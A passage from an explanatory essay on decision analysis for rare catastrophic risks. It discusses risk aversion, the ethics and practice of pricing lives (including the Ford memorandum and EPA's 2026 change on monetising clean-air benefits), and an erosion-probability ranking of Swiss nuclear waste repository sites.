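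Disasters also weaken the argument from pooling, because they strike many assets at once. Suppose a water authority with a risk tolerance of €200 million has 100 dikes, each with a 0.001 chance of a €10 million loss. The total expected loss is €1 million. If the dikes fail independently, the equivalent sure loss is €1.03 million, so the authority can ignore its risk aversion. If they all fail in the same storm, the authority faces a 0.001 chance of losing €1 billion, and the equivalent sure loss is €27.5 million. A risk-averse authority therefore can't assess its dikes one at a time. It needs the probability of every possible total loss, which *Evaluation of Expected Utility for Decision Analysis of Structures* (2004) derives for a group of identical structures.

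Hochrainer and Pflug add an objection that holds even for small losses. A government can build roads where they are most useful, but a disaster destroys roads at random and may cut a vital link. Losing €1 million of roads can therefore reduce traffic by more than an extra €1 million of planned investment would increase it. Spreading the cost among more people does not remove this difference. Hochrainer and Pflug conclude that governments should be risk-averse in such cases, but one could equally keep the formula risk-neutral and add the lost traffic to the failure cost.

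### Counting aversion twice

Most reasons for fearing a very large loss concern its consequences. A firm that loses €10 million may go bankrupt, lay off its workers and leave projects unfinished. If these consequences cost another €20 million, the total failure cost is €30 million. With a failure probability of 0.001, the risk-neutral expected loss is then €30,000.

If the owner chose a tolerance of €2 million out of fear of bankruptcy, the analyst should not apply it to the €30 million failure cost, which already includes bankruptcy. Doing so counts bankruptcy twice and makes a 1-in-1,000 risk equivalent to a sure loss of €16.2 million. Rockafellar and Royset warn against using risk aversion as a substitute for modelling the consequences. The safer order is to include in the failure cost every consequence that can be estimated, calculate the risk-neutral result, and then check whether any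 remaining aversion would change the choice. That check will often be a sensitivity test, because information about people's attitudes to risk is difficult or expensive to obtain, a problem that an OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis reports for such methods generally.

To justify being risk-averse about disasters, a public body needs a better reason than public opinion. *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) reviewed studies of whether people prefer a narrower range of possible losses when the average loss is the same, and found more evidence against this preference than for it.

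Spending on one very large risk also leaves less money for the others. The economists Martin and Pindyck show that society should not necessarily prevent every catastrophe that would be worth preventing if it were the only one. For example, if preventing each of four catastrophes were worth 30% of national income, the country could not spend 120% of its income on preventing them all, so it would have to consider them together when choosing which to prevent.

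### What building rules imply

In *Risk-Informed Decision Models for Low-Probability, High-Consequence Hazards*, Cha (2012) tried to infer attitudes to risk from past decisions. Cha interprets a rule as risk-averse if it requires more safety than the option with the lowest expected cost provides, and as risk-accepting if it requires less.

The results differ between hazards. San Francisco's rules for strengthening old masonry buildings against earthquakes appear risk-averse, especially for housing and taller buildings. In North and South Carolina, the building code councils suspended a rule on protecting houses from debris in hurricanes, which appears risk-accepting. For a nine-storey steel frame in Los Angeles, expected earthquake cost is lowest at a yield strength of 0.188 times the building's weight, compared with about 0.140 in the standard design.

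Cha measures each risk attitude by finding how far an exponential utility curve must bend to make the actual decision the best one. For wind loads on the steel frame in Charleston, the curve must bend so far that a loss of 1% of the maximum would be about 99% as bad as the maximum. Hardly anyone could hold that view, so it seems more likely that the code writers used different estimates of the costs and probabilities, or did not weigh them at all. An agency should therefore not take its own risk tolerance from existing codes.

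## Arguments for and against using money

The formula needs the failure cost and the action cost in the same unit, and a safety measure usually already has a price in money. An analyst who states the failure cost in deaths still has to decide how many deaths are equivalent to the price of a dike, which requires the same judgment as putting a money value on a death.

### The case for money

Money gives an authority a common unit for comparing projects. Suppose a dike engineer gives the worst possible flood 100 points, and a bridge engineer gives the worst possible collapse 100 points. Each engineer can rank the options for their own structure, but a finance ministry that can fund only one project can't tell whether preventing 5 points of flood is worth more than preventing 5 points of collapse. The ministry could compare the two if both engineers expressed the losses in euros.

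The same problem arises when an owner considers paying for research. The value of information has the same unit as the utility, and Straub and colleagues see an advantage in being able to tell an owner that removing an uncertainty is worth, say, €5,000. If the utility is the negative of the failure probability, a survey might instead be worth a reduction of 0.0002 in the probability of failure. The owner can't compare that with the survey's price of €100,000 without deciding whether avoiding failure is worth more than €500 million.

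Another argument for using money is that spending decisions imply a price whether or not anyone states it. A regulator who adopts a rule that saves 100 lives for $1 billion has in effect valued each life at $10 million or more. Stating the figure lets other people criticise it and compare it with the figures implied by other decisions. Kelman (1981), who gives this example in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, criticises the argument. He replies that the regulator considered lives and costs without using the $10 million figure, which somebody else calculated afterwards.

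Kelman is probably right about how officials reason, but inconsistent decisions have the same consequences however officials reach them. Van Dantzig's complaint that the state spent lavishly to prevent some deaths and refused small sums to prevent others would still be valid even if no official had ever thought of a price. A better reason for caution is that an implied price is accurate only if it accounts for all of the decision's benefits. If the same rule also saved $400 million in hospital bills, the regulator would have paid only $6 million per life.

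The legal scholar Cass Sunstein adds a psychological argument for weighing costs and benefits explicitly. People tend to judge a risk by how easily they can think of an example, so a recent disaster can draw money away from uses that would save more lives. Writing down the expected losses helps prevent this, but counting expected deaths without putting a price on them would give much of the same protection.

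### Objections to any trade-off

Some objections to pricing apply to any unit. Using the earlier formula without euros, u = −p_F − c_a/c_F, means accepting the same extra risk for the same saving as using the version in euros. The objection that it is wrong to accept a higher risk of death to save money therefore applies to both.

Other critics accept trade-offs and object only to the pricing. In *Pricing the Priceless*, the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling point out that many ways of setting environmental standards take costs into account. They criticize cost-benefit analysis for also turning health and nature into dollars. An analyst could address much of this criticism by reporting deaths and costs separately.

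Kelman argues that some acts are wrong because they violate rights, even if their benefits exceed their costs. In one of his examples, the police frame an innocent man for theft because the conviction will deter enough thieves to outweigh his suffering. Framing him would be justified if only suffering counted. Kelman sees a similar issue in air pollution that harms people with asthma, who may have a right not to be sacrificed for other people's slightly higher living standards.

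One reply is to rule out any option that violates a right and use the formula to choose among the rest. In *Defending Cost-Benefit Analysis*, a set of replies to Kelman, DeLong denies that using the method commits anyone to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most satisfaction. The economist Tyler Cowen likewise thinks it more reasonable to treat the result as a summary of efficiency, one consideration among many. In *A Defense of Risk Cost Benefit Analysis*, the philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2025) argues that even environmentalists can use the method, and that the ethical objections don't undermine its value to them.

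Rights are harder to apply to small risks than to framing an innocent man, because almost every activity puts somebody at some risk. US law on toxic air pollutants is an example. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required standards with an "ample margin of safety". According to *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), an advisory from the law firm Arnold & Porter, many of the pollutants were so potent that zero seemed to be the only acceptable limit. The number of chemicals made the work harder still. By 1990 the regulator had issued only eight standards, so a right to complete safety had protected people from very few of the pollutants. Congress then told the regulator to base its first round of standards on the best available controls.

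Kelman doesn't defend such an absolute right. In the versions of non-utilitarian ethics he finds most convincing, rights can conflict with one another and with the duty to make people better off. Somebody still has to trade these off, but by judging which matters more rather than by arithmetic.

Some philosophers, among them Joseph Raz, argue that two options can be incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they are not equally good. Suppose an authority can protect either a medieval church or a colony of rare birds from flooding, and judges neither choice better. It then learns that protecting the church would cost €1,000 less. If the two choices had been equally good, this difference should make protecting the church the better choice. If the authority still judges neither better, they were not equally good.

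The formula can't represent this judgement in any unit, because it gives each option one number, so one option must score higher or both must score the same. More thought about what it prefers may lead the authority to a ranking. But if the authority still hesitates after careful thought, reducing its judgement to a single number for each option attributes a preference to it that it doesn't have.

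A range of values represents the hesitation better. Suppose the authority would accept any value for the church between €2 million and €20 million. A €30,000 measure that lowers the probability of losing the church by 0.02 breaks even if the church is worth €1.5 million, so the authority should buy it whichever value in the range it uses. If the measure lowers the probability by only 0.01, it breaks even at €3 million. The result then depends on which value the authority uses, so it has to decide on other grounds.

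Lohmann (1997), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, objects to measuring things on one scale when nobody has any experience of comparing them. People do have some experience of choosing between such things, since every public budget requires it. But they have much less experience of putting a price on a colony of birds, so their survey answers may be little more than guesses.

Adding up gains and losses can hide who loses and whether they consented. Suppose a flood basin saves a town €10 million in expected damage and costs the farmers upstream €3 million in spoiled land. The net benefit is €7 million, but the farmers are worse off unless someone pays them. Cost-benefit analysis assumes that one person's gain can make up for another person's loss. In a 2007 paper on the method's philosophical problems, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls this assumption interpersonal compensability and considers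 it essential to the method but morally questionable.

If the farmers' loss is financial, the town can answer the objection by paying them at least €3 million, and paying exactly that would still leave it €7 million better off. Compensation works less well for a risk of death, because the person who dies can't receive it, and only the people at risk can say whether a payment in advance is enough. An analyst can at least report each group's gains and losses next to the total. The presidential order that governs US regulatory analysis directs agencies to consider "distributive impacts" and "equity" along with the other benefits.

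Measuring the flood damage in deaths instead of euros would not help the farmers. If the basin saved ten people in the town and put two farmers at risk of drowning, a total count of deaths would hide the risk to the farmers just as a total in euros would.

### Objections to money as the unit

*Rich people can pay more.* Suppose a safety measure lowers each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000. People in a rich district would pay €300 each for it, and people in a poor district would pay €60. Taken literally, this means a statistical life is worth €30 million in the rich district and €6 million in the poor one, mostly because of what people can afford.

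The usual reply is to apply one value per life to everyone, as the US Department of Transportation does. This works well when the general taxpayer pays for the measure. If the poor district must pay, a uniform value can make its residents worse off by their own judgement. At a uniform €14 million per life, the measure is worth €140 per person, so an authority would approve it at a cost of €100 each. The residents value it at €60 and might prefer to spend the money on heating or rent.

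Even with a uniform value of life, counting property damage in euros favours protecting wealthier households. A dike that protects €500 million of villas scores higher than one that protects €100 million of flats with the same number of residents. Analysts can give more weight to a euro lost by a poor household. With weights inversely proportional to income, a loss of €10,000 to a household with half the average income counts as €20,000. Any choice of weights, including equal weights, is a moral judgement.

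*Private choices may be a poor guide.* Economists often infer the value of life from the extra wages paid for dangerous jobs. Kelman objects that the people who take these jobs have few alternatives or an unusual taste for risk, so their wages understate what most people would want for accepting the same danger. He also argues that people may want public decisions to value life more highly than they do in daily life; a smoker, for example, can consistently vote for cleaner air. Both objections support using a higher figure, which an elected body could choose, but they don't justify giving up money as the measure.

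He raises a more awkward problem, which is that the valuation depends on what people have a right to. People usually demand far more to give up something they already have than they would pay to get it. Suppose farmers would pay €50 each for a small reduction in flood risk but would want €200 to accept an equal increase. An analyst valuing the harm from a new flood basin should use €200 if the farmers have a right to their present level of safety, but can use €50 if they don't. The analysis can't establish whether they have that right, because its result depends on the answer. The analyst can calculate with both figures, and in many cases they will lead to the same choice.

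*A price may change how people regard the thing priced.* Kelman compares pricing to a thermometer that changes the temperature of the liquid it measures. Bought praise is worth little, and people can show that they value something for its own sake by calling it "not for sale". Pricing something can also lead people to keep reconsidering its value. If officials often asked citizens how much they would take for their vote, the right to vote might come to seem less important.

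Some evidence suggests that offers of money have such effects. In 1993, the economists Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee surveyed residents of a Swiss village that was a candidate site for a repository for lower-level radioactive waste. About half said they would accept it. When the interviewers added an offer of yearly compensation, the share fell to about a quarter. But those residents were offered money for their consent, whereas an analyst who uses €10 million per death in a report on dike heights isn't offering anybody money, and most of the people the dike protects will never see the report. The effect could still matter among the officials who use such figures every day, though Kelman's essay supports this only with analogies, not measurements.

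*Weakly supported figures look exact.* Suppose a study estimates that a measure would prevent 37 deaths, but anything from 5 to 100 is plausible. Multiplying 37 by the US figure of $14.2 million gives $525.4 million, and the four digits suggest a precision that the study doesn't have. The result should be a range, from $71 million to $1.4 billion. If the measure costs $50 million, even the low end of the range justifies it, so the analyst can report the range without weakening the conclusion.

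The cost of the measure should be treated the same way. In *Alternatives to Cost-Benefit Analysis in Regulatory Decisions*, Ashford (1981) warns that costs are not more certain than benefits just because they are easier to express.

### The Ford fuel-leak memorandum

The best-known argument against pricing deaths is a calculation from 1973. Ford's Environmental and Safety Engineering division compared the cost of modifying fuel systems with the harm from fires after vehicles rolled over and leaked fuel:

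| | Number | Dollars each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths prevented | 180 | 200,000 | $36.0 million |
| Serious burn injuries prevented | 180 | 67,000 | $12.1 million |
| Burned vehicles prevented | 2,100 | 700 | $1.5 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.5 million |
| Modifying cars and light trucks | 12.5 million | 11 | $137.5 million |

The modification would have cost almost three times as much as the harm it prevented.

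According to the legal blog Overlawyered's summary of *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*, a 1991 paper by the law professor Gary Schwartz, the memorandum containing this calculation concerned American cars in general, not Ford's cars or the Pinto in particular. Ford wrote it for the federal road safety regulator, to support its objection to a proposed rule on fuel systems. The memorandum dealt with rollovers, whereas the Pinto, a small Ford, became notorious for rear-end collisions that could rupture its fuel tank. Schwartz was correcting the popular account, in which Ford used the calculation to decide that compensating burned Pinto drivers would be cheaper than spending $11 per car on a safer tank.

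The price of a death, $200,000, also came from the regulator, which had published it in 1972. About $173,000 of that was lost earnings, and only $10,000 was for the victim's pain and suffering. Lentz found that lost earnings understate what people will pay for safety, so the figure was probably far too low.

With the other figures unchanged, the modification would have broken even at about $690,000 per death. Consumer prices have risen roughly sevenfold since 1973, so the current US value of $14.2 million per death corresponds to about $2 million in 1973 dollars, almost three times the break-even price. People in 1973 had lower real incomes and would have paid less for safety than people today, but the conclusion still depended on a price per death that few analysts would now defend.

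Schwartz's correction leaves Ford open to blame for the Pinto's design, but it weakens the memorandum as an example of a company weighing its customers' lives against its profits. The calculation counted losses to society and was meant to influence a public rule. The memorandum is a better example of the danger of accepting a price without asking where it came from. It also supports stating the price openly, because a reader who can see $200,000 per death can quickly redo the calculation with another figure.

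### When only the benefits lose their price

In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on some of the health benefits of cleaner air. The change came with a new rule on nitrogen oxides from gas turbines, used in power plants, pipelines and factories. Nitrogen oxides contribute to ozone and fine particles, or soot. Both can damage the lungs, and fine particles also cause premature deaths.

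EPA's *Economic Impact Analysis for the New Source Performance Standards Review* (2026) explains why the agency will no longer put a dollar value on the benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone until it is confident enough in its models. Until then, it will report only the change in emissions. EPA argues that past analyses gave the public "a false sense of precision" by reporting single figures for very uncertain benefits. It objects in particular to multiplying each ton of pollution by a national average value, because the harm from a ton depends on the weather, local air chemistry and how many people live nearby. It also considers the health effects less certain where the air already meets federal standards.

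The costs stayed in dollars. The rule tightens the limits for some turbines and relaxes them for large, efficient ones that run less than 45% of the time. EPA doesn't know how many of these efficient turbines companies will build, so it considers two cases. The figures below cover 2025 to 2032, with costs discounted at 3%:

| | Two efficient turbines every five years | Four every five years |
|---|---|---|
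| Net saving | $33.8 million | $87.0 million |
| Total change in nitrogen oxides | 765 tons less | 220 tons more |

The rule looks much better in the case where it makes the air dirtier. Pollution no longer has a price, so the dollar total leaves out the harm from the extra emissions. EPA mentions this harm in a short paragraph but doesn't estimate how many people would fall ill or die.

The two rows cover different periods. The saving includes the fuel that each efficient turbine will save over a 30-year life, but the emissions stop at 2032. EPA's figures allow a rough correction. In the case with fewer turbines, those built in 2027 would cost an extra $3.9 million and save fuel with a present value of $14.3 million, for a net saving of $10.4 million. They would also emit 47 more tons of nitrogen oxides a year. If they do so for 30 years and the harm per ton stays the same, the net saving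 equals the harm when each ton does about $11,300 of damage, or about $8,900 at a discount rate of 7%. Building more of these turbines raises the savings and the emissions in proportion, so the break-even figures don't depend on how many companies build them.

This suggests a way to include the benefits while respecting EPA's doubts. The agency would only have to judge whether the harm from a ton of nitrogen oxides is probably above or below roughly $10,000, which doesn't require an exact value. If its range included that figure, it could report that the evidence didn't settle whether relaxing the limit was worth it. But a reader who knows only that emissions will rise by 47 tons a year can't judge whether the change is worth it.

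The critics mainly object that EPA treats costs and benefits differently. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that the agency discusses the uncertainty of its cost estimates in only a few lines and doesn't quantify it. The range in its costs reflects the number of turbines, not uncertainty about the cost of each one. Companies may also find cheaper ways to comply than predicted. If uncertainty justified a decision to stop pricing benefits, it would also justify a decision to stop pricing costs.

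They also dispute that past analyses hid the uncertainty. For decades, EPA's software has produced probability ranges for both the number of illnesses and their money value. For deaths from fine particles, the agency gave separate estimates from two major studies and warned readers not to average them. Scientific panels have repeatedly found that fine particles cause premature deaths and that the evidence supports assuming no safe threshold. Some recent studies find that each additional microgram does more harm when the air is fairly clean. EPA's doubts about average values per ton are more convincing, because the agency describes these values as a screening tool for cases where full modelling wasn't feasible. Still, those doubts seem a reason to widen the range.

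In 2024, EPA estimated the health benefits at $27 million to $92 million a year, according to the article *EPA moves to stop considering economic benefits of cleaner air*. The new analysis includes no such estimate. The 2024 figures were for the original proposal, so they don't apply to the final rule, which has different limits.

The EPA and its critics also disagree about what leaving out a price means. An EPA spokesperson told Axios, for *The fallout from EPA's pollution shift* (2026), that the agency can choose not to monetise a health impact and still consider and value it. The Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) replies that the agency's cost-benefit analyses will now count only the costs to industry. Both can be right, because officials can consider an unpriced benefit when they decide, but it counts as zero in a sum of dollars.

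It is less clear how much this affects the rules. Arnold & Porter explain that the limits for turbines are based on the best available technology, taking its cost into account, and that the law doesn't require EPA to weigh that cost against the value of better health. A federal court held in 1973 that no such calculation was necessary. The dollar comparison comes from presidential orders, and courts can't enforce it. Hubbell and Krupnick accept that these analyses often can't be the legal basis for a rule, but consider them critical to how the agency justifies its rules to the public.

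The change extends beyond turbines. The New York Times' *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) quotes an internal email saying that the new language will appear in the analyses for all proposals from EPA's air office. In the *Mercury and Air Toxics Update Repeal Petition for Reconsideration*, opponents of another repeal object that EPA failed to quantify health benefits there too.

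The turbine rule took effect on 16 March 2026. The same day, six environmental and health groups asked the federal appeals court in Washington to review it, and the oil and gas industry is also challenging it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Environmental Groups, Fossil Fuel Sector Challenge EPA Air Rule* (2026). NRDC's *Lawsuit Challenges New EPA Air Pollution Standards that Discount Human Life* gives the groups' case against both the limits on nitrogen oxides and the refusal to count the health benefits. The rule was still in force in mid-2026, when EPA (2026) corrected technical and typographical errors in its text.

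### Choosing a unit

Four questions help to decide whether to state a particular choice in money.

*May the decision-maker lawfully make the trade?* This question comes first because the answer can make the others irrelevant. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that EPA may not consider costs when it sets national limits on common air pollutants. When the agency tightened its limit on fine particles in 2024, it estimated up to $77 of health benefits for every dollar spent, but it could not legally have used that comparison to set the limit. In 2025 EPA asked the appeals court in Washington to strike the limit down, partly on the grounds that the agency had ignored the costs to businesses. Daly (2026) reports in *Appeals court rejects Trump EPA bid to abandon rule restricting deadly soot* that the court refused in June 2026. Kentucky's attorney general has published a petition asking the Supreme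 Court to review the ruling, so the law may still change. Where the law bars considering costs, an analyst can still estimate costs and benefits to inform the public, but should not present the result as a recommendation.

Money is the natural unit when the costs of failure and of action are both financial. For the contractor with the construction pit, failure means a flooded site and a repair bill, so the ethical objections to using money hardly arise. They matter more when failure could kill people or destroy something irreplaceable.

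*Is there a defensible price?* For small risks of death, many governments publish a value calculated by a known method. The analyst should check that the method fits, since a value based on lost earnings would repeat the mistake in the Ford memorandum. For a rare species or a sacred site, people on different sides of the decision may not agree on any figure, even as a starting point.

*Does the choice survive a wide range of prices?* Suppose a measure costs €3 million and lowers the probability of a dike breach by 0.002. A breach would do €200 million of damage to property, so the measure prevents €0.4 million of expected damage, and saving lives has to justify the other €2.6 million. The result depends on how many people a breach would kill:

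| Deaths in a breach | Expected deaths prevented | Break-even price per death |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.02 | €130 million |
| 100 | 0.2 | €13 million |
| 1,000 | 2 | €1.3 million |

If the authority considers any price between €3 million and €20 million reasonable, it should reject the measure in the first case and buy it in the last, without having to settle on a price. With 100 deaths, the decision depends on the price. The analyst should then report the break-even price of €13 million and leave the choice to whoever is responsible for the dike, because picking a price within the range would amount to making the decision for them.

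## A choice judged by exposure alone: the Swiss nuclear waste repository

An authority can choose between options without putting a price on failure if the options differ only in how likely failure is. Straub and colleagues assume this when they compare three possible regions for Switzerland's nuclear waste repository. They rank the regions by the probability of exposure, the chance that erosion removes all the rock above the repository within a million years. Exposure here doesn't mean that anyone receives a dose of radiation.

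### Three regions and thirteen criteria

Switzerland plans to bury its radioactive waste in Opalinus Clay, a rock layer 100 to 120 metres thick in the north of the country. Water barely moves through this clay, and cracks in it tend to close by themselves. Nagra, the cooperative responsible for disposing of the waste, had to choose between three regions where the clay lies at a suitable depth: Jura Ost, Nördlich Lägern and Zürich Nordost. It explains its choice in *Rahmenbewilligungsgesuch für das geologische Tiefenlager* (2025), part of its application for a general licence. The comparison covers a million years for high-level waste, such as spent fuel, and 100,000 years for low- and intermediate-level waste.

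The government's plan for choosing a site sets 13 criteria on safety and engineering feasibility:

| Group | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Properties of the rock | Spatial extent, barrier to water, geochemistry, release pathways |
| Long-term stability | Stability of the site and rock, erosion, effects of the repository itself, conflicts with other uses |
| Reliability of the findings | How well geologists can characterise the rock, explore its structure and predict its future |
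| Engineering | Strength of the rock, access and drainage |

Construction cost is not among them. The plan gives safety the highest priority and puts land use, ecology, the economy and society below it.

Nagra scored each region on each criterion, ranked the regions and compared them in pairs. For high-level waste, Nördlich Lägern came first or joint first on 11 criteria and was the sole winner on five. Nagra's *Why Nördlich Lägern?*, a web page about the 2022 proposal, instead lists seven criteria in favour of the region and six as equal. Both counts favour the same region, but neither shows how large each advantage is. Adding up ranks has the same weakness as scoring dike breaches from one to five, because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

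In 2014 Nagra proposed dropping Nördlich Lägern from the comparison because it considered a depth of more than 700 metres a disadvantage for a high-level repository. The nuclear regulator, ENSI, found the argument too weak, and in 2018 the government kept the region in. The planned repository would lie about 900 metres down in Nördlich Lägern, 700 metres in Zürich Nordost and 500 metres in Jura Ost. Nagra now considers the greater depth an advantage, partly because it protects the waste from erosion.

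### How erosion could reach the waste

Nagra's *Erosion* (2018), a booklet for the public, expects rivers and glaciers to do most to shape the future landscape of these regions. The model that Straub and colleagues describe combines three processes:

1. *River incision.* As the land rises, the main rivers cut down into it. The model calculates how low the river bed near each repository will be at a given time.
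2. *Local topography.* The hills above the repository wear down towards the level of the river.
3. *Glacial deepening.* A glacier can carve a trough well below the river bed, which a river cannot do.

Subtracting the total erosion from the depth of the repository gives the thickness of rock left above it. If the result is zero or less, the repository is exposed.

Suppose, with made-up figures, that the ground above a repository is 100 metres higher than the nearest river. Over a million years the river cuts down by 200 metres and the hill wears away to the river's new level, so the ground loses 300 metres. A glacier then carves a trough 250 metres deeper, which brings the total loss to 550 metres. A repository that started 900 metres below the ground still has 350 metres of rock above it, but one that started at 500 metres is exposed.

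Past erosion gives some guidance on future rates. Nagra (2022) describes gravel that rivers left on hilltops in northern Switzerland one to two million years ago, which marks where the rivers ran before they cut down to their present beds. For the licence application, Nagra also drilled 11 boreholes, 50 to 300 metres long, into deposits from the ice ages. In the safety report submitted with the application, Nagra expects erosion to be somewhat slower in future, partly because hard limestone lies beneath the softer rock near the surface. Nagra adds that today's carbon dioxide emissions may considerably delay the next glaciation of the site.

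Nobody can measure how fast the land will rise over the next million years, or how many glaciers will come. Nagra therefore asked experts to estimate the uncertain inputs using a set procedure. Landgraf, Schnellmann and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the effects of long-term landscape evolution on the overburden*, explain that the procedure preserves each expert's estimates, so their disagreement remains visible as uncertainty. They represent some uncertainties with probabilities and others with a wide range of scenarios.

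The calculation then averages in the same order as for a dike, first over the random quantities and then over the epistemic inputs, such as the rate at which the land rises. This gives one probability of exposure for each region.

These probabilities are harder to check than those for bridges or dams, which engineers can compare with observed collapses, because no one has observed a repository for a million years. The comparison between regions is probably more reliable than the probability for any one of them, because many errors would affect all three in the same direction. For example, if the experts have underestimated how fast northern Switzerland is rising, they have also underestimated the probability of exposure in all three regions.

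### From the full formula to −p_F

Straub and colleagues reduce the general formula, u = −p_F · c_F − c_a, to a single term by making three assumptions:

1. *No exposure, no consequences.* If rock still covers the repository after a million years, the failure cost is zero.
2. *The same consequences everywhere.* If erosion exposes the repository, the failure cost is some fixed amount c_F, which nobody knows but which is the same in every region.
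3. *No difference in price.* The action cost c_a is the same in every region.

As a constant, c_a drops out, which leaves −p_F · c_F. Dividing by c_F then gives

u = −p_F.

The analyst doesn't need to know c_F, because the region with the lowest probability of exposure is the best choice whether exposure costs a million francs or a trillion.

Straub and colleagues point out that Nagra did not choose the site this way. Their ranking supported the assessment of erosion, one of the 13 criteria.

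### What the comparison found

Nördlich Lägern has the lowest probability of exposure. Nagra considers exposure within a million years extremely unlikely in all three regions.

Straub and colleagues then calculated the information value of the uncertain inputs, and found that it was zero for all of them. Three of the inputs show why:

| Input | Effect on the probability of exposure | Region with the lowest probability |
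|---|---|---|
| Rate at which the land rises | Large in all three regions | Always Nördlich Lägern |
| River level at a reference point | Large in combination with the rate of rise | Always Nördlich Lägern |
| How deep a glacier can cut into one class of rock | Small, and only in Nördlich Lägern | Always Nördlich Lägern |

(In a few extreme cases, random error in the simulation obscured which region was best.)

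Learning how fast the land rises would not help a government choose between the regions, because a faster rise makes exposure more likely in all three and leaves their order unchanged. The rate would still look very important in an ordinary sensitivity analysis. Its Sobol' index is large in every region, so learning it would greatly improve the estimate of each probability. A government that wanted to tell the public how safe the repository will be would therefore have good reason to study the rate further.

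The glacial input could change the choice more easily, because it affects only Nördlich Lägern, the preferred region. If glaciers could cut much deeper into the rock there than the experts expect, the region might no longer rank first. The effect is too small for that over the range the experts considered plausible.

Learning two inputs together can change a decision even when learning either one alone would not, so Straub and colleagues also checked the rate of rise and the river level jointly. A fast rise combined with a low river gives a high probability of exposure in every region, but Nördlich Lägern is still the best. They conclude that more data on the model's inputs would not change the choice.

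That conclusion depends on the experts' ranges, which may be too narrow, and on the model, which has no input to learn about for any process it leaves out. One of the paper's authors also works for Nagra, and Straub and another co-author helped to develop the erosion assessment. These ties are no reason to reject the result, but an independent team using its own ranges would test it better.

The ranking doesn't seem to depend on defining failure as complete exposure. In a separate discussion of erosion, Nagra considers where at least 200 metres of rock will remain above the clay, which it regards as a safe amount for the clay to keep sealing its own cracks. This test is stricter than exposure because the clay could become leaky long before all the rock above it has eroded. Jura Ost's result is sensitive to how the local hills and valleys develop. The other two regions do very well, and Nördlich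 Lägern has the larger margin.

### Information value as a probability

When utility is −p_F, information value is a reduction in the probability of exposure. Suppose site A has a probability of exposure of either 0.001 or 0.003, with equal chances, depending on an unknown property of the rock, and site B has a probability of 0.0025. Without a survey, the authority would choose site A, because its average probability is 0.002. If a survey showed that site A's true probability was 0.003, the authority would switch to site B and lower the probability of exposure by 0.0005. The chance of this result is one in two, so the information value of the survey is 0.00025.

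This figure is enough to decide which survey to do first, but not whether a survey is worth its price. This one costs 20 million francs, so it would be worth doing only if avoiding exposure were worth more than 80 billion. To judge that, the authority would still have to put a price on failure.

This problem doesn't arise in the Swiss case. If no result could change the choice, a survey made only to improve that choice has zero value, whether measured in francs or any other unit.

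### When the probability alone is enough

The three assumptions are convenient, and it is worth checking how much depends on them. For two sites with probabilities of exposure p_1 and p_2, failure costs C_1 and C_2, and action costs c_1 and c_2, site 1 is better when

p_1 · C_1 + c_1 < p_2 · C_2 + c_2.

If the action costs are equal, or if the authority has decided to leave them out, this becomes

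p_1 · C_1 < p_2 · C_2.

Only if the failure costs are also equal does it reduce to p_1 < p_2. Without that condition, the site with the lower probability can be the worse one:

| | Site 1 | Site 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of exposure | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Severity, in any unit | 10 | 1 |
| Expected loss | 0.010 | 0.002 |

Site 1 is half as likely to fail as site 2, but its expected loss is five times as large. It would be the better choice only if exposure there were less than twice as severe as at site 2. An analyst who ranks sites by probability therefore needs to show only that the ratio between their severities is smaller than the ratio between their probabilities, not that the severities are equal.

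There is a good argument that severity is roughly equal in the three Swiss regions. Nagra assumed the same waste and largely the same underground layout in each, so that it would compare the geology and not the designs. Anything erosion uncovered would therefore be much the same in each region.

The timing could differ, though. Radioactive waste becomes less dangerous as it decays, so exposure after 300,000 years would be worse than exposure after 900,000. Erosion would usually take longer to reach a deeper repository, so exposure at Nördlich Lägern would tend to be less severe as well as less likely. Allowing for the timing would then strengthen the case for that site. The way the waste surfaces may also matter, because a glacier that ground up the repository might spread the waste differently from a river that slowly uncovered it.

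The cut-off at a million years is another simplification. It gives full weight to exposure in the last year of the period and none to exposure a year later, so a site where exposure was very likely soon after the cut-off could look perfect. An analyst can check for this by moving the cut-off and seeing whether the ranking changes.

The action costs are probably not equal. Nagra says that building becomes more challenging at greater depth, although it considers proven methods sufficient in every region. The repository at Nördlich Lägern would be the deepest, so it may well be the most expensive to build. The stronger reason for leaving out the costs is that the government's plan puts safety above economic considerations. Excluding costs for this reason, rather than because they are equal, means that no saving, however large, would justify even a slightly higher probability of exposure.

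The ranking by −p_F covers only one way the repository could harm people, which is erosion exposing the waste. Long before that could happen, small amounts of radioactive material might seep through the clay into the groundwater. A region that was safe from erosion but had leakier rock would rank well by −p_F despite being a poor choice overall. The other criteria were therefore needed, and Straub and colleagues claim only that Nördlich Lägern is the best region with respect to erosion.

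### What discounted money would do

An analyst who insisted on money could put a price on exposure, discount it to the present and add the cost of building the repository. Over a million years, discounting would decide the result almost by itself. The table shows how many times smaller a loss becomes when discounted at a constant rate:

| Yearly rate | Loss in 10,000 years | Loss in 100,000 years | Loss in 1 million years |
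|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10⁸⁶ | 10⁸⁶⁰ | 10⁸⁶⁰⁰ |
| 0.1% | 22,000 | 10⁴³ | 10⁴³⁴ |
| 0.01% | 2.7 | 22,000 | 10⁴³ |

Suppose that exposure of the waste in a million years would destroy as much as the world now produces in a year, roughly $100 trillion, or 10¹⁴ dollars. At an annual discount rate of 2%, that loss would have a present value of 10⁻⁸⁵⁸⁶ dollars. Even at 0.01%, it would be about 10⁻²⁹ dollars. The repository would be built within the next few decades, so discounting would reduce its construction cost far less. A region where building was one franc cheaper would therefore be chosen, even if exposure were certain there and impossible elsewhere.

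At very low discount rates, the date of exposure also matters. At 0.01%, the same loss in 100,000 years would still have a present value of about $4.5 billion, so a difference of 0.001 in the probability of exposure would be worth $4.5 million. At 2%, bringing the loss forward to that date would make no practical difference.

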